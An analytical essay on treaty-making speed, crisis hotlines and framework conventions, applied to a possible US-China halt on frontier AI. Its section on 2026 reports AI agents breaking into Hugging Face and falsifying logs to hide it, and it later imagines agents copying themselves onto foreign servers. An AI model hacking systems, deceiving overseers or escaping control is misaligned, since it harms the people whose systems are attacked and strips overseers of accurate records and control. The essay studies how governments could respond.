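On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Obama threatened to bomb Syrian government targets. The United States and Russia then agreed on a framework for removing Syria's chemical weapons, which the United Nations' *Letter dated 19 September 2013 from the Permanent Representatives* (2013) dates to 14 September. The final talks, in Geneva, had taken three days. According to Al-Monitor (2013), Syria had a week to declare its chemical weapons sites, inspectors were to have access to any site by November, and the weapons were to be out of the country by mid-2014.

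The negotiators had to invent very little because the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already defined the weapons, banned them and set out how a state must declare and destroy them. beSpacific's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) notes that Syria agreed to join the convention and to apply it provisionally before it formally took effect for Syria. The convention also had an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and some of its experts were in Damascus with a UN mission on the day of the attack. The inspectors who would check the stockpile arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the convention formally bound Syria.

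Syria also had a strong reason to accept. A comment in the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that President Assad could no longer use the weapons and that only giving them up could spare him punitive strikes. This limits what the case can show about AI, because two great powers were agreeing on what a much weaker country would have to do. In a halt to frontier AI, the United States and China would be binding themselves, and nobody could threaten either of them as Obama threatened Assad.

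The last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, close to the deadline. But the declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. The compliance time in the table therefore covers only the weapons that Syria chose to declare. Inspectors of an AI halt would have the same difficulty with chips that a government had not reported.

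### The *Titanic*

The governments that responded to the sinking of the *Titanic* had no general treaty on ship safety to build on. Thirteen countries sent delegates to a conference in London in November 1913 and signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS, on 20 January 1914. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board and a patrol to watch for ice in the North Atlantic. The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but war broke out in August 1914 and it never entered into force. Some countries put parts of it into their own laws, and the ice patrol went ahead. A second convention, signed in 1929, took effect in 1933, more than two decades after the sinking.

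States agreed on new radio rules much faster. A conference to revise the 1906 radio convention was already due to open in London in June 1912, and its delegates signed the new text on 5 July, less than twelve weeks after the Titanic sank. The delegates who drafted SOLAS had no existing text to amend and no conference already scheduled, and when they finished, only about six months remained to ratify it before the First World War began.

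### Crises that led to no treaty

All these cases ended in some kind of agreement, which makes states look quicker than they are. Crises after which governments talked but failed to agree are left out because there is no agreement date to measure.

After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety accepted no new legal duty, even though they already had a treaty and a secretariat and were considering a specific proposal. *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Čavoški, 2013) identified serious weaknesses in how Japan had carried out the convention, including a regulator without enough independence. Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the treaty's safety requirements. The parties met in Vienna to consider it in February 2015, nearly four years after the meltdowns, but could not reach consensus and adopted a non-binding declaration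 instead.

Three Mile Island did not lead to a convention either, only to talks that ended in advisory guidelines. Those guidelines saved a great deal of work for the drafters of the conventions after Chernobyl, so an effort that falls short after one accident can still speed up drafting after the next. The Geneva test ban conference of 1958 to 1962 was useful in a similar way. These cases give some support to drafting a standby agreement even if governments are unlikely to sign it soon.

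Other agreements did follow, but slowly. States adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 began to spread.

### What research on negotiation length finds

Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, examined 168 multilateral agreements to test whether the length of the talks varied with the number of parties, the involvement of international and nongovernmental organisations, and how long the agreement was meant to last. One factor that did affect the length was whether a nonstate actor had made the first proposal.

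Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), analysed 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. The test ban talks, among three governments, fit this pattern, but the talks after Chernobyl do not, since 62 states agreed on two texts in under four weeks.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) has the most useful result for a halt. In a random sample of agreements on different issues, those without a fixed end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. Fearon's model predicts this. But governments may also prefer to put end dates on easier or less important matters, in which case adding one to a halt agreement would shorten negotiations by less than half.

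All three samples include only agreements that states concluded, so they too leave out talks that collapsed. None of Simonelli's hypotheses concerns whether a disaster set off the talks. Measuring how much time a crisis saves would require comparing similar negotiations with and without one. Governments sometimes reach agreements quickly without a crisis. India and Sri Lanka, for example, concluded a trade agreement in 1998 after 26 days.

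### The test of 2026

This year's AI incidents provide limited evidence of how quickly Washington and Beijing respond. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported, citing Reuters. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents.

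The announcement came 71 days after the disclosure. The United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their hotline. This comparison makes the present governments look faster than they have been, because so far they have only announced that a channel will exist. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. VOA gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of what the channel might handle, but does not claim that the attack led to the channel.

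Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on at present. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, written before the attack, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an American-Chinese arms control agreement on AI but argued for a rapid move to one, drawing on the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s. That period is an awkward model for a rapid agreement because the test ban took years to negotiate. A worse incident might produce a faster response, but ten weeks of diplomacy after an attack that killed nobody is weak evidence either way.

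### A warning of days, weeks or months

In all of these cases, states took at least three weeks after the crisis to agree on a text, so governments with only days of warning should not expect to negotiate a halt. They could instead make parallel announcements, as the nuclear powers did in 1958, and hope that nobody resumes development, or they could activate a text they had already accepted.

States have applied existing rules to new cases within weeks. The clearest example is the agreement on Syria's chemical weapons. Similarly, the UN Security Council's Resolution 1373 imposed counter-terrorism duties on every member state 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both relied on institutions whose powers states had agreed on long before. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention or its inspectors, and the United States and China can each veto a Security Council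 resolution. With several weeks' warning, they might finish a halt agreement if they had already settled its definitions and inspection methods, but they probably could not settle those from scratch in that time.

Within several months, states could agree on something like the Chernobyl conventions, with light duties and a loosely worded trigger. If they had already negotiated for years, they might also manage something like the 1963 Moscow treaty, which became possible when its parties dropped whatever they could not check from outside. A comparable AI agreement might halt training only in the largest data centres, which satellites can find. States could agree on this more quickly, but the dangerous work might move to smaller sites, much as nuclear testing moved underground after the Moscow treaty.

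Even the Chernobyl timetable may be too slow if AI systems take over AI research. If research became ten times faster, the five months between the accident and the adoption of the conventions would allow about four years of progress at the ordinary rate. The conventions also required a thirty-day wait before they took effect, which would add another month.

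## Crisis channels and standing talks

A government with only days of warning cannot negotiate a treaty, but it can use a crisis channel to propose a halt within minutes. Two governments that have never agreed on what counts as a frontier training run will not settle the definition by exchanging messages during a crisis. Officials do that slower work in standing forums, which are bodies or series of talks that meet regularly, whether or not there is a crisis. There they draft texts, argue over definitions and meet the people they may have to deal with in a crisis.

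The United States and China announced both a crisis channel and standing talks in September 2026. Some people were comparing the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), although that line was not actually a telephone.

### The Washington–Moscow line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive, decode and translate one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev had his replies read on Radio Moscow to save time. The American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

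The link used teleprinters, which print messages typed at the other end of a line. A cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated. Moscow therefore received American machines with the Latin alphabet, and the American terminal at the Pentagon received Soviet machines with the Cyrillic alphabet. Operators encrypted each message with a tape of random characters that they used only once. Each government delivered its tapes through its embassy in the other's capital. The method was well known, so neither side had to reveal anything about its secret ciphers.

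Writing gives a leader time to consult advisers before replying, and it leaves both governments with the same record of the exchange. Operators tested the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, by sending literary passages and other nonpolitical texts. The tests meant they would notice a fault within an hour or two, and kept them in practice on machines their leaders hardly ever used.

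Washington and Moscow first made serious use of the line in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. They exchanged about twenty messages in a week. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* on 8 June, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet and might otherwise have mistaken the flights for an intervention.

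### Duties to notify

The 1963 memorandum left each government free to decide when to use the line. An agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, signed and in force on 30 September 1971, added duties. Each government must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each government must report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if war could result. Each must also give advance notice of missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction. The hotline is the main channel for urgent messages under the agreement.

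Governments must judge whether an incident "could create a risk of war", and an embarrassed government may decide that it could not. Reporting a planned missile launch towards the other country requires no such judgment, because the government launching the missile knows its direction days ahead. An AI agreement could likewise combine both kinds of duty, requiring notice of every training run above an agreed size and immediate notice of a suspected loss of control. The routine notices would be easier to enforce and would give the operators regular work.

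The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in September 1987 and opened the following April, handle routine notices. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Duty officers staff them around the clock and exchange standard forms over dedicated links, while the leaders have a separate hotline. The centres began with notices of missile launches, and later arms control treaties added notices of inspections and weapons movements. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices. Russia suspended that treaty in February 2023 and stopped sending the notices it required. It said it would still report missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, so the operators had work to do even after relations had collapsed.

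### Lines that went unanswered

On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged surveillance plane landed on the island with 24 crew. The two presidents had had a hotline since 1998, but American officials called their counterparts for hours without reaching anyone willing to speak for the Chinese government. China held the crew for eleven days.

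The two countries added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese ministry declined, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The equipment worked in both cases. In 2023 Beijing refused contact to show its displeasure, which a government can do only if contact is optional. It has treated meetings the same way. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the two militaries' talks on safety at sea stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. Chinese officials have also long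 suspected that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

The silence of 2001 probably also had a more ordinary cause. Leaders in Beijing had to find out from their own navy what had happened and agree on a position, and no official wanted to pick up the phone before they had. A minister who takes a call has to say something, but a duty officer can acknowledge a written message without committing anyone, provided the two governments have agreed in advance that an acknowledgement means only that the message was received. If the line were also tested hourly, the caller would know that silence was deliberate.

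A hotline can also fail because nobody uses it. The Soviet Union was slow to announce the Chernobyl accident, and a government whose own laboratory has lost control of a model will have similar reasons to delay. No equipment can solve that problem, but a duty to notify helps a little, and it helps more if the other side might find out anyway.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments' accounts of their September summit nearly match. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet, according to which the countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". In the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables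 and understandings* (2026), the two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", will hold the next exchange "in November 2026", and "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Both governments described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither claimed that the channel already existed, and neither mentioned a halt.

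China's Commerce Ministry gave more detail three days after the summit. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue and had already held a first session during trade talks in New York and Washington. Trade negotiators do not usually lead AI safety talks. Both men are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, but the arrangement exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times reported objections from two Chinese ministries.

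Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he thought later talks might also cover how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control, which is the subject closest to a halt. Before the two governments met in September, the Center for American Progress (2026) had urged them to discuss loss of control.

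Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent afterwards reported the unwritten understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions. There was no comparable news about the incident channel, which, as far as is publicly known, was still not working in early December. The two presidents expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

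The militaries have a separate track for crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that their working group on the subject met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November in Washington. The September summit called for a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Nobody has explained how this track would connect to the AI channel if an AI agent broke into a military network.

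Much of the AI channel's basic design is also missing. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

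The experts VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face in July would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, so a channel built to Chan's standard might not have been used during this year's most alarming incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks. Accidents matter more for a halt, because a government under attack would be unlikely to propose that both sides stop work.

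None of these experts expects the channel to do more than carry notices. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense times will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A company's report on how its model escaped could help a rival build a similar model or attack the company's systems, so the company's lawyers would want to send as little as possible. Before the September talks, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that even a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point.

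Trump expected less. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

### The messages for a thirty-day halt

Suppose AI agents from an American laboratory have copied themselves onto servers in several countries, including China, and the US government wants China and the United States to stop frontier training for thirty days. The table shows an invented exchange of messages, with the parts that officials could write beforehand.

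| Message | Contents | What officials could write beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert, from Washington | What happened and when, which systems are involved, whether copies have reached Chinese networks | The form and the definitions it uses |
| 2. Acknowledgement, from Beijing | Time of receipt and the official in charge | Everything but the time and the name |
| 3. Questions and answers | What Beijing needs to judge the alert and protect its networks | A standard list of questions |
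| 4. Proposal, from Washington | A thirty-day halt, the training runs and sites it covers, the starting time, when reports are due | Everything but the starting time and any exceptions |
| 5. Reply, from Beijing | Acceptance, refusal or a changed term | A short form for each answer |
| 6. Confirmation, from each side | Which companies it has ordered to stop, and by when | The form, a list of companies and model orders |
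| 7. Status reports, from each side | What the covered sites are running, with explanations of anything unusual | The form and the timetable |
| 8. Renewal, from either side | By day 25, a proposal to extend; otherwise the halt ends on day 30 | Everything but the decision |

The two countries have to exchange six messages before both have stopped, not counting technical questions: the alert, the acknowledgement, the proposal, the reply and one confirmation from each side. At twelve hours a message, as with Khrushchev's letter, this would take three days. With agreed forms in both languages and staff on duty at both ends, an hour a message seems achievable. Most of the remaining delay would come from the technical questions and the leaders' decisions, which the forms could not shorten very much.

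The fourth message can be short only if the two governments have already agreed which training runs a halt would cover. Otherwise it opens a negotiation. The sixth message depends on each government having the legal power to stop its companies. Drafting the reply as a blank form also makes refusing easy, though after a quick refusal Washington would at least know to stop waiting.

Neither country will want to stop first, so the proposal should name a common starting time, such as noon Greenwich time the following day, and let either side withdraw if the other's confirmation has not arrived by then. This leaves a small uncertainty, which computer scientists call the two generals problem. If any message might get lost, whoever sends the last confirmation cannot know that it arrived. Adding more acknowledgements does not help, because the sender of the final one has the same doubt. On a line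 that operators test every hour, the doubt should be slight, and a government that found it had stopped alone could restart within hours.

Officials from both countries would have to agree on these forms and translate them together, probably after several meetings about what "training run" means in each language. Preparing a crisis channel to start a halt therefore depends partly on having a forum for such meetings.

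### The seismologists who prepared a test ban

In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their instruments to detect and locate earthquakes and underground explosions. The group had no say in whether a nuclear test ban was a good idea or whether the monitoring would be good enough for one. American and Soviet seismologists could therefore work together while their governments disagreed about the ban.

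The group's first report, in 1978, proposed a network of about fifty stations. It then tested its ideas on a growing scale:

- From October to December 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as the time a tremor arrived, over the network that weather services use.
- In 1991, stations in 34 countries sent complete recordings to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington.
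- From January 1995, a third trial ran continuously, and it grew into the seismic part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The multilateral talks on that treaty opened in January 1994, more than seventeen years after the group's first meeting, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996. The Geneva talks of 1958 to 1962 had lasted longer and failed, partly over monitoring. The end of the Cold War explains much of the difference, but the negotiators of the 1990s also had a working prototype and a generation of experts who had run it. They had to add other instruments, such as detectors for radioactive particles, and they argued over on-site inspections until the last weeks. Good monitoring did not persuade every government, and the treaty still needs more ratifications.

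An AI group of this kind could count chips, compare ways of measuring compute and try to tell training from ordinary use of a model. The seismologists could practise on thousands of earthquakes a year, which no government had a motive to conceal, and their records revealed few secrets. The AI group would have to study activity in data centres that companies want to hide from competitors. The nearest substitute for an earthquake would be a test facility where one team runs known workloads and another, perhaps from a rival country, tries to identify them from outside.

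### A committee for disputes

Once a halt began, each side would soon see something that looked like cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for this in 1972, when they agreed in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) on the first limits on their missiles and missile defences. That December they created the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to discuss suspicious activity and work out procedures for dismantling old weapons.

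In its first years the commission settled several complaints. American analysts had noticed new silos in Soviet missile fields and suspected they would hold extra missiles. The Soviet side explained they were for launch control, and later observation supported this. The Soviet side complained that shelters over American silos blocked its satellites' view, and the United States made them smaller and eventually stopped using them. In 1976 the Soviet side told the commission that it was behind schedule in dismantling old launchers and accepted a new deadline. These explanations were easier to give because the talks were private, so neither government had to back down in public.

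But the commission had no power to issue rulings. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Soviet representatives said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989. Critics in Washington concluded that the commission buried complaints. That seems fair for Krasnoyarsk but too harsh for the 1970s, when both governments wanted the limits to last.

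A body overseeing a thirty-day halt to AI development would have to sit continuously from the first day, since one that met twice a year would be useless. It would need engineers who could explain within hours why a supposedly idle data centre was drawing so much power. Drafters could settle its membership, secrecy rules and list of standard questions years in advance.

### Which forums could do this work now

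The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that the United States work with China, through the US-China dialogue, on guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and on preparing verification measures. This is one of 23 recommendations in its report responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' statement. Others would give American engineers verification work to bring to the talks. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would receive at least $84 million a year and lead a consortium with industry to build test facilities for verification and one data centre whose activity outsiders could fully check.

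IFP uses "pacing" to mean setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and encouraging any developer that crosses one to move people and chips into safety research or into applying existing models. It does not recommend a halt, and under pacing AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The verification tools would still be useful for a halt, because under either policy inspectors would need to see what a data centre is running.

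The report also recommends tighter controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, to extend the American lead and give the United States more time and leverage. A Chinese official who read both recommendations might reasonably wonder whether the joint work on verification was meant to restrain both countries or only China. Under IFP's criteria, policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious countries. It would be easier to show that the joint work meets this standard if Chinese engineers helped design the tests from the start.

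Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping such exchanges separate from negotiation. Technical experts from key agencies would meet often to share research on assessing and reducing risks, and might discuss red lines later, once they had built some trust. The Group of Scientific Experts worked in much the same way, and its history suggests that the approach can succeed but can take a very long time.

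A standby agreement needs a forum that survives elections. The United States and China held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, with White House and State Department officials leading the American side and the foreign ministry leading the Chinese side. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that channel did not outlast the change of American administration. A treaty-based commission or a technical group with data to exchange every week would be harder to drop.

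The United Nations has a forum with far wider membership, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and scheduled its first two annual meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments and other participants share experience and discuss international cooperation on subjects including AI safety, human rights and the needs of poorer countries. A new scientific panel of forty experts presents its annual report there. The mandate excludes military uses of AI, and the meetings end with a summary by the two co-chairs, so the Dialogue has no authority to negotiate a halt or settle a complaint about one.

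China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, Yeni Safak reported, while Trump opposes anything he considers global regulation. For now, the scientific panel is probably the more useful half of the arrangement for a standby agreement. If its forty experts agreed on a common way to measure training compute, Washington and Beijing could use it without publicly accepting direction from the UN.

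## Framework conventions and dormant protocols

Once officials have settled what counts as a training run, they need a treaty to put the definition in. When governments agree that a problem is serious but not on what each should do, they often adopt a framework convention first and leave specific duties to later protocols. They have used this method for the ozone layer, the climate and tobacco. Researchers have proposed it for AI, and a halt could be one of the protocols.

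### What goes where

As the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), a framework convention normally has at least three kinds of clause. Some state the objectives. Others impose broad duties, such as taking "measures" against the problem, which bind the parties despite being vague. A third kind creates bodies to continue the work, usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where all member states meet regularly.

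A protocol supplies the quantities, dates and checks. The conference of the parties usually adopts it, and each state then decides whether to ratify it. A convention can also contain some detailed rules itself. The 1989 Basel Convention regulated shipments of hazardous waste in detail and left liability for damage to a later protocol. Villalobos and Maas call this arrangement a hybrid and recommend one for AI.

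Most protocols are open only to states that have joined the convention or are joining it at the same time. A state can join the convention without joining its protocols. For example, the United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol. Some protocols are also open to states outside the convention. The United States has joined two protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, on child soldiers and on the sale of children, without ratifying the convention. A halt protocol might also need to be open to such states, because a government that dislikes global regulation could accept a narrow pact with its main rival more easily than a broad convention on AI.

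### Unwritten, unratified or inactive

A diplomat who says that a protocol is "waiting" could mean any of three things, which leave very different amounts of work.

| Situation | Example | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| States have not agreed on a text | The pathogen-sharing annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, as of December 2026 | Negotiation, adoption, ratification, entry into force |
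| The text is agreed but not in force | The Kyoto Protocol from 1997 to 2005 | Enough ratifications |
| The provision is in force but not activated | The International Criminal Court's rules on aggression before July 2018 | Activation |

The pathogen annex is not yet a dormant protocol because its text has not been agreed. The Kyoto Protocol was dormant for seven years because too few parliaments had approved it, and a crisis would not necessarily have made the others act faster. The states that had ratified the aggression rules had already obtained that approval. A halt might have to start within days, and without some legal shortcut, only an arrangement like the one for aggression would be fast enough.

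### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments began treaty talks in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC sprays, as several of them had already done at home. The European Community preferred to cap production capacity, which would have left its manufacturers room to grow.

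The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 did not limit any chemical. Its parties promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures". But the same conference asked the UN Environment Programme to reopen the talks on CFCs, with the aim of adopting a protocol in 1987.

Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the loss. The protocol froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it in stages to half that level by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. The convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after delegates adopted the protocol, and the protocol entered into force in January 1989.

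The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits through an unusual procedure called adjustment. A proposal must circulate for six months before the parties meet, and they must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties. It binds all of them, including any that voted against it, without further ratification.

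The adjustment procedure covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment turned the 50 percent cut in the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000 and took effect in March 1991. The amendment added other substances, including carbon tetrachloride, but took effect only in August 1992. In November 1992, another adjustment brought the phase-out in developed countries forward to 1996.

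A halt protocol could put its compute threshold in an annex and let the parties lower it by adjustment. The ozone timetable would be too slow for this. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. The parties could use adjustment to extend the halt to smaller training runs, but not to research on algorithms unless the text already listed that research. Voting would not help if the United States and China were the only parties, because either could block any change.

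The ozone talks had advantages that talks on an AI halt lack. A few companies made most CFCs, just as a few now train frontier models, but the chemical companies could expect to sell substitutes. The American government also pressed for strict limits on CFCs in 1987, whereas it now opposes international regulation of AI.

### The climate

Governments adopted the climate convention in May 1992. It gave developed countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. It also gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", a phrase everyone could accept because it left open when, if ever, countries such as China and India would have to limit their emissions.

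In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate binding targets for developed countries only, and to finish in 1997. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. The parties met their deadline that December by adopting the Kyoto Protocol. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. The protocol took effect without the United States in February 2005, eleven years after the convention by Villalobos and Maas' count.

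The parties to the Kyoto Protocol had no quick way to set new targets when the first ones expired in 2012. They adopted targets for 2013 to 2020 as an amendment, which needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

In a halt, the equivalent bargain would be over whether a country that is behind must stop when the leader does or may catch up first. A framework convention could use a vague phrase about fairness to hide this disagreement, and both governments could sign it while expecting opposite things from the protocol. Kyoto's negotiators finished on time, but the largest emitter never joined, so a deadline for drafting a halt protocol would not be enough to ensure that the most important countries take part.

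### Pathogens

Governments also left the hardest question in the WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, the terms of pathogen access and benefit sharing, to a later annex. Countries where a new disease appears are supposed to share samples and genetic data quickly. In return, many poorer countries want a dependable share of the vaccines and medicines that companies develop from them.

WHO member states hoped to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2026, but they needed more time. A WHO statement, republished by Africa Global Village as *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the main agreement until they finish the annex. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that in September delegates were still discussing what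 "pathogen with pandemic potential" means, what a country must do when it detects one, and how laboratories and databases would take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), issued after a further session in November, gives the target as May 2027, two years after the main text.

Making signature depend on the annex protects poorer countries, because richer ones cannot collect the benefits of better disease surveillance and then lose interest in sharing vaccines. But it also means none of the agreement binds anyone while the talks continue. If an AI convention depended on a halt protocol in the same way, a dispute over the halt would also delay duties that nobody objected to, such as reporting incidents.

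### The crime of aggression

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for the gravest international crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, included aggression, which roughly means a country's leaders waging a plainly illegal war. The negotiators could not agree on a definition or on when the court could try the crime, so they left both for later. The ICC's member states settled both by consensus in Kampala on 11 June 2010.

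Even then, the court could not use the new provisions until two conditions were met, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report on the facilitation on the activation of the jurisdiction* (2017). A year had to pass after thirty members ratified the Kampala amendments, and the members had to take a further decision after 1 January 2017, by the majority needed to amend the treaty. Liechtenstein ratified first, in 2012, and the amendments entered into force for it a year later, but it could not have used them if attacked. The thirtieth ratification came on 26 June 2016.

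Members met seven times between March and November 2017 to prepare the decision. They agreed at the outset not to reopen the Kampala text, but disagreed about whether it let the court try the leaders of a member that had not ratified the amendments for attacking a member that had. Some governments argued that it did, unless the leaders' country had filed a declaration opting out. They asked why the Kampala resolution would otherwise let a state opt out before ratifying. Others replied that no country should have to opt out of an amendment it had never accepted. Some of these governments said they could not support activation unless the decision made this clear, and pointed out that the decision could not pass without the votes of states that had not ratified.

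The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Activation of the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression* (2017), a resolution that members adopted by consensus on 14 December, activated the court's jurisdiction over the crime from 17 July 2018. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Activation of the Crime of Aggression in Perspective* notes that the resolution also excluded crimes committed by nationals of members that had not ratified the Kampala amendments, or on those members' territory. The exclusion applies when a state refers a case or the prosecutor opens one independently. The amendments had already protected nationals of countries outside the court in the same circumstances. The UN Security Council can still refer a case against anyone, but its permanent members can veto a referral.

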